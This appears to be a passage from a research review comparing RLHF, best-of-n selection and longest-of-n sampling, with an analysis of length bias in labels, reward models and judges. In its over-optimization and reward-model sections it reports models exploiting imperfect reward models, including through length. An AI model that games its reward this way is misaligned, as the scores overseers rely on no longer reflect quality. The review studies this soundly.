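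The KL penalty hardly deters rambling that the SFT model already does fairly often. In the earlier example, longest-of-8 raised the share of rambling answers from 10% to 57%. A model trained to do the same would move 0.67 nats from the SFT model, which would lower its reward by 0.027. On *WebGPT*, moving about four tokens closer to the target length would offset that. Longest-of-8 also avoids exotic padding, since it only returns what the SFT model wrote. The penalty can thus explain why length-only PPO did no worse than longest-of-8, but not why it did better.

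The runs without the penalty were meant to test the idea, and their results are mixed. The fall in win rate on RLCD, from 64% to 51%, is weaker support than it looks, because the answers also grew from 98 tokens to 163, far beyond the target of 120. At an average length of 163, the average reward cannot exceed 0.64, so this run did poorly even on the reward it was trained to maximize. The answers may have been worse because they were padded, because they were too long for a chat reply, or because the training had become unstable. On Stack Exchange, removing the penalty barely changed the length or the win rate. The three-point drop on WebGPT is within the margin of error.

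One rival explanation is that the two methods lengthen different answers. Some SFT answers in the *WebGPT* setting are very curt. Asked which of four mixtures a magnet will separate, the SFT model replied only "paper cups and plastic cups", which is also wrong. A model that learned to avoid curt replies but otherwise changed little would gain only a few tokens on average, yet it might win noticeably more often. Longest-of-8 also avoids most curt replies, but it picks the longest answer even on prompts where the usual one was already long enough, and losses on those prompts may offset its gains on others.

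Alternatively, PPO may improve the answers regardless of what it rewards. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers. At a temperature of 0.9, a 7-billion-parameter model makes random errors, and concentrating its probability reduces them. The longest of eight samples is, if anything, more likely than the others to contain such an error, because each token is another chance to make one and a model that has become incoherent often keeps writing. Xin and colleagues discuss mathematics experiments in which even random rewards raised scores, perhaps because the training algorithm strengthened the model's existing tendencies.

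If something similar happened here, ordinary PPO benefited too, and part of the shared gain that seems to come from length would come simply from being trained. The *WebGPT* numbers are a reason to take this possibility seriously, since six points is a large gain for 18 extra tokens.

Two controls that take little compute would help settle the matter, but Singhal and colleagues report neither. The first is to draw eight SFT answers and keep the one closest to 118 tokens instead of the longest. If that answer won about 56% of the time, moderate length would be a sufficient explanation. The second is a PPO run with a random reward, which would measure the benefit of training itself.

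### Longest-of-30 on chat models

Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) also tested picking the longest sample, as a baseline in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*. The paper is mainly about a method that draws many answers and keeps the one that agrees best with the others. They used five chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For the baseline, they drew 30 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.3 and kept the one with the most characters.

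They compared this with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. GPT-4o judged the answers on two benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2.0, it compares the model's answer to each of 805 prompts with GPT-4's answer, and the figures below are length-controlled win rates. In MT-Bench, it scores answers in 80 two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, with no correction for length.

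| | AlpacaEval, greedy | AlpacaEval, longest-of-30 | MT-Bench, greedy | MT-Bench, longest-of-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.4% | 10.5% | 5.72 | 5.67 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.0% | 15.2% | 5.90 | 6.03 |
| Llama 2 70B | 22.8% | 19.8% | 6.50 | 6.59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.4% | 29.8% | 7.54 | 7.22 |
| Llama 3 70B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 8.29 | 8.22 |

Choosing the longest of 30 samples lowered every model's AlpacaEval score, by 3.5 percentage points on average. The average MT-Bench score fell by 0.04 points, though two models improved and one accounted for most of the decline. The samples contained better answers, but length was a poor way to find them. When Prometheus, a small judge model, chose among 30 samples drawn the same way, the average scores rose by 1.7 percentage points on AlpacaEval and 0.13 points on MT-Bench.

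This result is compatible with the 57% that longest-of-8 achieved on Stack Exchange, because the experiments measured different things. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval removes the estimated effect of length, which is the advantage longest-of-n is supposed to exploit. The longest samples were worse than greedy answers after this correction, but it is unclear whether they would have won an ordinary comparison, because Wu and colleagues give no uncorrected win rate for this baseline. They plot the answer lengths without printing the numbers, and describe the longest-of-30 answers as far longer than those of their main method, which were slightly longer than greedy ones.

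MT-Bench is the closer parallel to Singhal and colleagues' test because it does not remove the advantage that longer answers get. On MT-Bench, the longest sample roughly tied with greedy decoding, much as longest-of-8 roughly tied with the SFT model on WebGPT and RLCD. Wu and colleagues also tested a method that chose answers by their similarity to the others, as measured by a text-embedding model, and it tended to pick long ones. It lost 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and gained 0.03 on MT-Bench, and they suspect that length explains the difference.

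The starting models differ even more. Meta had already trained the Llama chat models on human preferences. If preference tuning lengthens answers to roughly the length judges prefer, the longest of 30 samples from a tuned model will often be too long, even if picking the longest would have helped before tuning. Wu and colleagues' experiment therefore cannot test the selection claim, which is about sampling from an SFT model. It does suggest that one can't expect a further gain from applying longest-of-n to a preference-tuned model.

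The low temperature also matters, because at 0.3 the 30 answers to a prompt resemble each other more than they would at 0.9, and the longest may just add a few sentences on the same points. But the greedy baseline was not unusually strong. Ordinary sampling at the same low temperature did about as well as greedy decoding on the two models for which Wu and colleagues report it.

The studies also used different judges. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o, while Singhal and colleagues used a mixed panel of older OpenAI models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured how LLM judges respond to answers padded with filler. Llama and two other judges preferred the padded versions, Claude preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. The choice of judge could plausibly change whether the same longest-of-n answers win.

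### Newer models and newer rewards

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026, with a judge picking the better answer from an SFT model and a preference-tuned one. The same is true of training on length alone. The newer experiments instead study reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, and measure whether the answer is correct.

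Keeping the longest sample is a clear mistake on that measure. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues drew 20 responses per question from four open reasoning models. They compared the response with the longest chain of working, the one with the shortest, and a random one. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems.

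| | Random | Longest | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 47.7% | 28.9% | 63.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.5% | 37.8% | 60.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 68.9% | 56.7% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 78.2% | 58.9% | 83.3% |

The longest chain scored between 12 and 19 points lower than a random one. Endless loops are not the reason, because Hassid and colleagues had already discarded responses that were unfinished at the limit of 32,768 tokens. They also found that harder questions need longer chains on average, but this does not help choose among answers to the same question.

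*OpenThoughts* (2025) also found that the shortest of several responses usually beat the longest. With a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the shortest was right on 20 and the longest on 11. But the shortest isn't always the best choice. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranked ten samples per question by length and found the highest accuracy among the short to moderately long ones. One might also expect a judge's ratings of chat answers to rise and then fall with length, though they may peak at a quite different length.

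These results don't carry over directly to preference tuning. A mathematics problem has one right answer, and a long chain of working often means the model made a mistake and went back, whereas a longer answer to a question about insomnia may just contain more advice. The reasoning experiments mainly show that picking a model's longest output can work badly, even with models far stronger than LLaMA-7B.

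In training, the closest thing to a length-only reward is one that Xin and colleagues built for mathematics. It gives points for a properly formatted solution, plus a bonus that peaks when the response fills half the available length, and does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 36.6% on three benchmarks before training. It reached 53.0% with a reward for correct answers, 51.6% with a reward for format alone, and 56.8% with a reward for format and length together.

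Most of the gain here came from format, so this is not evidence that length alone suffices. The match on the other models is also looser than it first appears. Xin and colleagues report that their reward reaches at least 92% of the correctness-trained model's *score*, but that score includes what the model could do before training. Counting only the improvement, the figure is 85% for a Llama model and 78% for the largest Qwen model. Still, as in Singhal and colleagues' work, a reward that does not measure quality but has a sensible target recovers much of the gain from one that does. Xin and colleagues take this as a sign that training draws out abilities the model already had, and they expect little from their method when the starting model is weak.

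*ToolRL* (2025) trained models to call outside tools, adding a target-length term that favoured 512 tokens of reasoning to the rewards for format and correctness. The reasoning became longer, but performance changed little. By 2026, practical interest had largely shifted from lengthening outputs to shortening them. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) proposes a bonus for shorter answers in open-ended tasks, given only to answers that the quality reward already favours.

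### Missing comparisons

The most useful missing result is the win rate of best-of-8 with a reward model on Singhal and colleagues' prompts. It would show whether longest-of-8 failed because length is a poor way to choose or because the eight samples from that SFT model included nothing much better. If the reward model's choice had also won only about 50% on *WebGPT*, the failure of longest-of-8 would be little evidence that length is a poor way to choose. Wu and colleagues compare choosing by a judge model with choosing by length, but on chat models that were already preference-tuned.

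The longest samples also haven't been rated by people in either study. Singhal and colleagues used only simulated annotators. Wu and colleagues asked four volunteers to compare some of their methods with greedy decoding, but left out the longest-of-30 answers. People may tire of a rambling answer and rate it lower than a language model would, or they may skim it and be impressed, but neither study tested this.

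No one has varied the number of samples from which the longest is picked. If win rates peak at a moderate length, the longest of two or three samples might do better than the longest of eight, particularly on RLCD, where picking the longest of eight doubled the average length. The experiment would need no training, and Singhal and colleagues have already drawn the samples.

Finally, the evidence covers only PPO on one 7-billion-parameter model. Singhal and colleagues also trained with DPO and found that it lengthened answers in all three settings, from 100 to 164 tokens on *WebGPT*, but they report no win rates for those models, so it is unknown whether either shortcut would match DPO. Larger SFT models could change the result in either direction. Their long answers contain less rambling, so picking the longest sample should be safer, but fewer of their answers lack detail that extra length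 could add.

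## Experiments that keep the highest-scored sample

Best-of-n with a reward model keeps the sample with the highest learned score instead of the longest, and comparing it with RLHF on the same reward model shows what the training adds. Published results are mixed on which method performs better, but they more consistently show that both tend to produce longer answers.

### Selection and PPO from one reward model

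Dubois and colleagues ran the fullest comparison. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 10,000 example answers, drew two answers from this SFT model for each of 10,000 further instructions, and paid crowdworkers to pick the better one. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it for best-of-n, for PPO on another 20,000 instructions, and for expert iteration. In expert iteration, developers run best-of-n on new instructions and fine-tune the SFT model on the winners, hoping a single answer will then be as good as the best of n. The team also repeated the procedure with simulated annotators as labelers and judges.

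The table gives win rates against Davinci003 on the 805 test instructions. The lengths are in characters, for models trained on the crowdworkers' labels.

| | Win rate, people | Win rate, simulated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 44.3% | 36.7% | 278 |
| Expert iteration | 45.7% | 41.9% | 458 (from best-of-16) |
| Best-of-n | 50.7% | 45.0% | 565 (n = 16) |
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% | 683 (after 40 steps) |

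Best-of-n achieves 59% of PPO's gain over the SFT model when people judge the outputs, and 82% in simulation. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so PPO's 4.4-point lead with human judges suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one, and its 1.8-point lead in simulation could easily be chance. DPO, which the team tested only in simulation, tied with PPO at a 46.8% win rate.

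The n that produced the 50.7% is not quite certain. The result appears as best-of-1024 in the main results, but as best-of-16, rounded to 51%, in a later table. Best-of-16 is more plausible, since Dubois and colleagues report that about 16 samples worked best.

The paper also gets the unit wrong for one of its average lengths. Its main text lists 278 characters for the SFT model, 570 characters for best-of-16 and "637 tokens" for PPO. The PPO figure should be in characters, as it is in the appendix, because answers were limited to 300 tokens. The best-of-16 and PPO figures differ from those in the table because they come from the models trained on simulated labels.

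Win rate and length rise together down the table, but this would be expected whether or not length explains the wins, because a method that optimizes the reward more strongly will increase everything the reward model favors, good or bad. Comparing best-of-128 with PPO is more informative because their answers were almost exactly the same length, with best-of-128 averaging 680 characters. Since about 16 samples worked best, best-of-128 presumably won no more than 51% of comparisons, while PPO won 55%. Part of that gap may come from random errors in the best-of-128 answers, because the team sampled best-of-n candidates at a temperature of 1.0 and PPO answers at 0.7.

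Length alone was not enough to win comparisons. The original LLaMA-7B, before any fine-tuning, wrote 950 characters on average and won 6.5% of comparisons. GPT-4, instructed to keep its answers short, averaged 504 characters and won 69.8%.

Expert iteration did worst of the three methods. Its 1.4-point gain in human evaluations is within the margin of error, and the trained model's answers gained only about 63% as much length as those of best-of-16. Later methods imitate best-of-n more closely. *BOND* (2024) derives a formula for the distribution of best-of-n answers and trains the model to match it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of such training can at most make the model as good as best-of-n. Going further takes repeated rounds.

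### Why a learned reward picks long answers

The crowdworkers' instructions covered helpfulness, natural language and accuracy, but not length. Still, they chose the longer answer in 62% of pairs, so a reward model trained on their choices will tend to score long answers higher.

Selecting the answer with the highest reward then amplifies this tendency. If reward correlates with length at ρ, the selected answer is longer than average by ρ·mₙ standard deviations, where mₙ is the average of the largest of n standard normal draws (1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.59 for n = 128). This is the earlier longest-of-8 calculation with reward and length swapped. If ρ is 0.5 and lengths have a standard deviation of 30 tokens, best-of-16 adds about 26 tokens and best-of-128 about 39.

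The lengths Dubois and colleagues report only partly fit this pattern. Going from 4 to 16 samples added 86 characters (117 per unit of mₙ), and going from 16 to 128 added 115 (139 per unit). At those rates, the first four samples should have added 120 to 140 characters, but they added 201. The difference in temperature may explain the excess, because the team sampled the SFT baseline at 0.7 as well. If so, some of the added length came from sampling at a higher temperature and not from the reward.

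Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length to illustrate two ways a reward model can mislead. In the first, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is always better, and selection then favors answers so long that this is no longer true. In the second, informative answers are both better and longer, but selecting for length does not make an answer informative. They also report having seen models trained with RLHF write very long answers when a short one would have been preferable.

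However, a learned reward does not always favor longer outputs. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), RLHF doubled the length of summaries of Reddit posts, but it quickly shortened summaries on a different task, where the reward was for staying consistent with the source article.

### An earlier result in favor of selection

In 2021, Nakano and colleagues found that selecting the highest-scored sample improved answers more than reinforcement learning did. In tests of their largest web-browsing model, which had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred best-of-64 answers to single answers from the SFT model in 68% of comparisons. They preferred the PPO-trained model's answers to the SFT model's in 58%, although both methods used the same reward model.

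Some of the explanations that Nakano and colleagues offer are specific to browsing. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more web pages, and the reward model can assess afterwards which visits were useful. Other explanations apply more widely. PPO needs careful tuning, unlike best-of-n. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers from the SFT model and its best-of-n versions, so its scores may have been less reliable for PPO's answers.

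The team also tuned the SFT model's training time and sampling temperature carefully, and this alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and the PPO model. When RLHF is compared with a poorly tuned SFT model, better SFT settings might therefore produce part of the measured gain.

Nakano and colleagues compared the methods by preference, not by length. Under the normal approximation, longest-of-64 would match PPO's 58% if length correlated with the labelers' verdicts at about 0.12, and it would match best-of-64 if the correlation were about 0.28. Both correlations are weak, but length may not reach even these levels, since longest-of-8 won just 48% when Singhal and colleagues tried it with a much smaller model on questions from the same project.

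### Over-optimization

In theory, selecting too strongly on an imperfect score can make answers worse. Gao and colleagues measured where the improvement stops. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores "gold". They trained much smaller reward models on its labels, then used best-of-n and PPO to raise the small models' scores. Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. This is called over-optimization, where answers increasingly score well because of the small model's errors.

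Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the SFT model, they found that the gain in gold score follows

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β log d) for PPO.

α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly the reward model's errors lower it. The two methods have different coefficients, and larger reward models have a smaller β. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

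The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. Suppose α = 1 and β = 1/3. The gold score then rises by 0.59 at n = 4 and by 0.75 at the peak, around n = 25, but by only 0.46 at n = 1,024. Testing only n = 4 would miss a fifth of the available gain, and testing only n = 1,024 would badly underrate selection. Testing PPO at only one number of training steps can underrate it in the same way. A fair comparison therefore needs the best n for best-of-n and the best stopping point for PPO.

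Dubois and colleagues ran PPO for 390 steps, but win rates peaked after 40 to 80. They traced much of the later decline to inconsistent labels. Best-of-n showed over-optimization when they flipped 25% of the simulated labels at random, but not when they flipped 17.5% or none. Length did not always grow with over-optimization. In the PPO run on human labels, answers shrank from 683 characters at 40 steps to 496 at 200, while in the simulated run they grew from 638 at 20 steps to 863 at 80.

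How far selection can usefully go also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true reward, K the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise this ceiling. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so the largest useful n grows in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The team then repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The best achievable gain grew as the square root of log M, as predicted.

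Over-optimization is still a practical problem for developers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an early training recipe for the Beam language model peaked and then collapsed as the model exploited its reward model. DPO and related methods also over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that correcting for length does not fix the problem and may make it worse, so length is evidently not the only weakness that training exploits.

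### Equal n, equal divergence and equal cost

A claim that best-of-n "matches" RLHF can mean several things, depending on what the comparison holds equal.

One option is to give both models the same number of attempts. When Nakano and colleagues drew 64 answers from the PPO model as well, the result was hardly better than best-of-64 from the SFT model. They suggest that PPO had made the answers less varied, leaving less to choose from. Results can be very different on other tasks. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) compares models at different stages of reinforcement learning on writing programs that draw pictures, a task that involves no preference data. The lead of the later models shrank as the number of attempts grew, but by extrapolation it would vanish only at between a million and 100 million attempts for each model. The selection claim concerns a different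 number, which is how many attempts an early model needs to match one answer from a later model.

Comparisons at equal KL divergence tend to favor best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that PPO moves much further from the SFT model for the same improvement, and *ExpBoN* (2026) describes best-of-n as competitive with RLHF or better by this measure. PPO falls short of the exact RLHF optimum, which best-of-n nearly reaches. It can also increase the divergence by changing the model in ways that don't affect the reward, such as habits of wording. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. When they compared best-of-n and PPO at equal scores from the small reward model instead, the two looked much more alike, and PPO eventually reached the higher gold score. They ran PPO without a KL penalty in most experiments because they had found that the penalty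 did little more than stop training early.

Comparing methods at equal inference compute favors RLHF, because with only one answer per prompt there is nothing to select from. With more compute, developers can draw more samples or use a bigger model. Nakano and colleagues found it efficient to do some of both, so they drew more samples from larger models, with 4 at 760 million parameters and 64 at 175 billion.

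In Dubois and colleagues' setup, PPO reached its best performance in under two hours on a machine with eight GPUs, while generating 16 answers to each of 20,000 instructions took about four hours. Best-of-16 avoids PPO training, but after roughly 10,000 prompts its sampling would have taken as long as that training. Lambert notes that expensive "Pro" versions of chat assistants often use related techniques that require extra computation for each query.

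The selection claim allows any feasible n. If it is true, it would therefore help explain where the gain from preference tuning comes from, but it would not make longest-of-n a low-compute replacement for tuning.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Only one recent study appears to compare best-of-n with preference training under the same reward model and also report answer lengths. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, started from SFT versions of two open models and trained a reward model for each on human preferences. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with the SFT model's. These are the results for the ordinary reward models, before any correction for length:

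| | Best-of-8 | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8%, 638 characters | 61.7%, 1,089 characters |
| Gemma2-9B | 65.8%, 756 characters | 59.8%, 1,135 characters |

DPO's answers were 71% longer on Qwen and 50% longer on Gemma, but they won less often. If GPT-4 had simply preferred longer answers, DPO would have won more often.

This doesn't show that selection beats training in general. Zhao and colleagues trained DPO on 8,000 pairs of answers from an existing dataset, using the reward model only to decide which answer in each pair was better. Best-of-8 chose among the SFT model's own answers, so the same reward model scored different answers for the two methods. The team left out PPO because it takes a lot of computing power and is sensitive to settings.

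Other recent studies report lengths for reinforcement learning alone. Many use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO on a reward model doubled the average answer length of the chat model Qwen3-8B, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), a model trained on a reward that correlated strongly with length was reaching the 1,024-token limit by step 60.

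Best-of-n cannot keep increasing length like this, because it only returns outputs sampled from the SFT model. But none of these studies ran best-of-n with the same reward, so it is unclear whether the additional length led to any improvement that selection could not have produced.

The prompts used in training also affect response length. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), the base model's responses to open-ended prompts averaged 466 tokens. With a reward model, training on chat prompts raised this average to 729, but training on mathematics prompts lowered it to 400.

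### What a tie would show

If best-of-16 and RLHF won equally often under the same reward model, the SFT model could already write answers about as good as the tuned model's at least once in every 16 attempts or so, and the reward model could pick them out. Training would have made such answers routine, but not much better than the ones selection finds.

A tie between best-of-n and RLHF is no evidence for the selection claim, which requires the score to be length itself. Both methods would favor whatever the reward model rewarded, whether that was accuracy, clear structure, length or some mixture, so a tie could occur in any of these cases.

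RLHF can fall behind best-of-n even when the reward model ranks answers well, so a difference between their results can also mislead. Best-of-n needs only a good ranking, but reinforcement learning also needs the scores to be far enough apart. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that a reward model with a perfect ranking can make training slow if its scores barely vary. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that PPO results also drop sharply when the reward model and the model being trained are built on different base models.

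Comparing best-of-n with longest-of-n on the same samples would better test whether a reward measures more than length, but Singhal and colleagues did not make this comparison. If the reward reflected quality only through length, and the judge always preferred longer answers, best-of-n could not win more often than longest-of-n. Results so far come from separate experiments, but they suggest a large difference. Under the normal assumption, Zhao and colleagues' win rates for best-of-8 imply that reward correlated with the judge's score at about 0.60 for Qwen and 0.39 for Gemma. Length correlated with the judge's score at no more than 0.18 in Singhal and colleagues' settings. The models, prompts and judges all differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A reward model that had only learned to prefer a moderate length could also beat longest-of-n.

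## Preference for length in human labels, reward models and judges

A preference for length can enter when people compare answers, when a reward model is trained on those comparisons, and when a judge compares the finished models. Human labels show a modest preference for longer answers. Reward models from 2023 amplified this into a strong preference, but several current reward models show little of it, and some penalize very long answers. LLM judges vary widely in their preference for length.

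### Human labels

The simplest measure is how often the longer answer in a pair won. If length made no difference, it would win half the time. Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer won 55.7% of the time on *WebGPT*, 59.6% on Stack Exchange and 63.1% on RLCD. Only the *WebGPT* figure comes from people who compared two answers side by side. The RLCD figure involves no human judgment and reflects only that a model told to be unhelpful often writes short replies.

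In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois and colleagues found that their simulated annotators chose the longer answer 64% of the time, close to the 62% reported above for crowdworkers. A single crowdworker agreed with the majority vote of three others 66% of the time. Length therefore predicts a crowdworker's choice nearly as well as another crowdworker's judgment does, although the 62% and 66% may not refer to the same pairs. People also chose answers containing lists 69% of the time. Lists tend to make answers longer, so part of the apparent preference for length may be a preference for lists.

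*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages. Three people and a GPT-4 judge evaluated each of 21,690 pairs of answers, and both the people and the judge slightly favored the longer answer. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, the judge chose the longer one about 60% of the time, and people chose it a little more often. Beyond 100 words the advantage shrank. Watts and colleagues suspect that very long answers often contained gibberish, because many models write these languages poorly. The two answers in a pair came from different models, so a longer answer may also have won because a better model wrote it.

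The decline at large gaps may help explain why longest-of-8 failed on *WebGPT* and RLCD. Under the normal approximation used earlier, a judge who picks the longer of two answers 64% of the time gives scores that correlate with length at about 0.43. If that correlation holds for two answers from the same SFT model, longest-of-8 should win about 67% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues used the *AlpacaFarm* SFT model and nearly the same simulated annotators in these two settings, and longest-of-8 won 48% and 52%. Their different prompts could account for some of the shortfall, but a judge can also prefer the longer of two ordinary answers without preferring the longest of eight.

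### How a small imbalance becomes a strong correlation

The reward models trained on these labels favored length much more strongly than the labels did. Their scores had the correlations with length used earlier: 0.72 for *WebGPT*, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD, each averaged over sets of eight answers to the same prompt. By the same normal approximation, the labels themselves correlated with length at only 0.18, 0.30 and 0.40, respectively.

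Much of this increase is a statistical effect. A label depends on accuracy, tone, the labeler's tastes and a good deal of chance, and a reward model can reproduce only the part it can predict. Length is easy to detect, so its full influence remains while much of the rest is lost. Length therefore accounts for a larger share of the model's scores than of the labels, even though its influence has not grown. The scores of a reward model that could detect only length would have a correlation of 1 with length, even if the longer answer had won only 51% of the time.

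The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a reward model predicts the labels as well as the features it can detect allow, and length is one of those features. Then

corr(reward, length) = corr(labels, length) / corr(labels, reward).

The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs gives the denominator, again by the normal approximation.

| | *WebGPT* | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
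| Longer answer wins in the labels | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Expected correlation of reward with length | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Measured correlation | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

A reward model that gave length exactly the weight the labels justify would thus show a correlation of about 0.5. The Stack Exchange model is close to that. The other two exceed it by about 0.2, which suggests that they relied too much on length. Some of the excess could also arise because they scored fresh answers from the SFT model, whose lengths may vary differently from those in the labeled pairs.

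On RLCD, length bias in the labels cannot fully explain the correlation between reward and length. Singhal and colleagues retrained the reward model on data in which longer and shorter answers won equally often, and the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. The model may have learned to reward something that usually takes more words, such as elaboration.

However, reward models do not inherently favor length. Singhal and colleagues also trained one on harmlessness labels, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. Refusals are short and usually harmless. PPO with this reward model did not lengthen the answers.

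### What the reward models learned with confidence

Singhal and colleagues then examined how reward models learn individual pairs. They trained each reward model for five epochs, or passes through the data, and at each epoch recorded its confidence on every training pair. Confidence is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one, so it is positive when the reward model's ranking matches the label and negative when it doesn't. They discarded the first epoch as too noisy and averaged the rest. They then grouped the pairs by average confidence and calculated how often the preferred answer was the longer one in each group.

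Most pairs had an average confidence near zero, meaning that the reward models barely distinguished between the two answers even after several passes through the same pairs.

When the reward models were confident, they usually scored the longer answer higher. People had usually preferred the longer answer in the pairs that the models confidently got right, and the shorter one in the pairs that they confidently got wrong. Between these extremes, the share of pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer rose steadily with the model's confidence in the answer people chose. The pattern was clearest on *WebGPT*.

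Singhal and colleagues conclude that a small number of "easy" pairs, in which the longer answer wins, may have a disproportionate effect on training. The pattern is weak evidence for that. If a reward model scored answers by length alone, all its confident predictions would favor the longer answer, whichever training pairs had led it to score that way, so the grouping cannot identify those pairs.

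Retraining without the suspected pairs is a better test. Singhal and colleagues did this by keeping about half of each dataset, which they describe as the low-confidence examples. The correlation with length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack Exchange, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. Accuracy fell on all three, by more than ten points on Stack Exchange. The easy pairs may therefore explain a good part of the correlation on Stack Exchange, but not much of it on the other two. Training without the low-confidence pairs instead also produced a strong preference for length.

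The low confidence is probably the more important finding. On *WebGPT*, the trained reward model was less than six points more accurate at predicting human choices than a rule that always picks the longer answer. A 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter ones, so size was not the main obstacle. If reward models can't learn much else from the labels, even a weak preference for length will dominate their scores.

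### Reward models that penalize length

The preference for length was still common in 2024. Hu, Song and colleagues asked GPT-4 for ordinary, concise and detailed answers to the same prompts and scored them with ten widely used reward models (*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, 2024). All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. The detailed answers also contained more information, so the ranking could have been correct, although Hu and colleagues call it length bias.

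A fairer test varies length while keeping the answer correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this with grade-school mathematics problems. They collected a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had a language model rewrite the correct solutions more verbosely, to an average of 477 words. A reward model that rewards correctness rather than length should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often in either version. The table shows how often five reward models scored the correct solution higher.

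| | Correct solution, concise | Correct solution, verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The old reward model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of about equal length, but it usually chose the correct one when it was much longer. The four newer models identified most of the correct solutions, but their scores fell by 7 to 25 points when those solutions became wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbose answers, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected.

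Part of the penalty may be deserved, because a 477-word solution to a simple problem is tiresome to read and the rewriting may have introduced mistakes. But a wordy correct solution is still better than a wrong one, and the AllenAI model ranked the wrong one higher 44% of the time.

Making a solution almost three times as long is an extreme change, and best-of-n depends more on how reward varies with length among a model's own answers to one prompt. Fein and colleagues measured this with 64 answers per prompt from a small Llama chat model. The four newer reward models' scores were barely correlated with length, with correlations between −0.06 and +0.13 on general instructions and within 0.03 of zero on mathematics problems.

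Comparing these correlations directly with the 0.55 to 0.72 reported by Singhal and colleagues would exaggerate the improvement. The old DeBERTa model clearly favors length, yet its correlations in this test were also fairly low, at 0.17 on general instructions and 0.30 on mathematics. Some of the drop must therefore come from the test itself. For instance, the answers came from a chat model rather than an early SFT model, and may have included fewer very short replies.

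The results differ when answers to different prompts are pooled. On a standard benchmark for reward models, the newer reward models' scores correlated with length at between 0.27 and 0.47. As explained earlier, a pooled correlation is a poor guide to the correlation among answers to the same prompt, and this one may also reflect stronger language models writing answers that are both longer and better. Published claims about length bias are hard to compare unless readers know whether the correlation was pooled or measured among answers to the same prompt.

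By the earlier arithmetic, choosing the best of eight answers with a reward that correlates with length at 0.72 makes the chosen answer about one standard deviation longer than average, compared with about a seventh of a standard deviation at a correlation of 0.1. Training can still lengthen answers much more than selection does, as it did in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, where answers doubled in length.

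### Padding and truncation tests for judges

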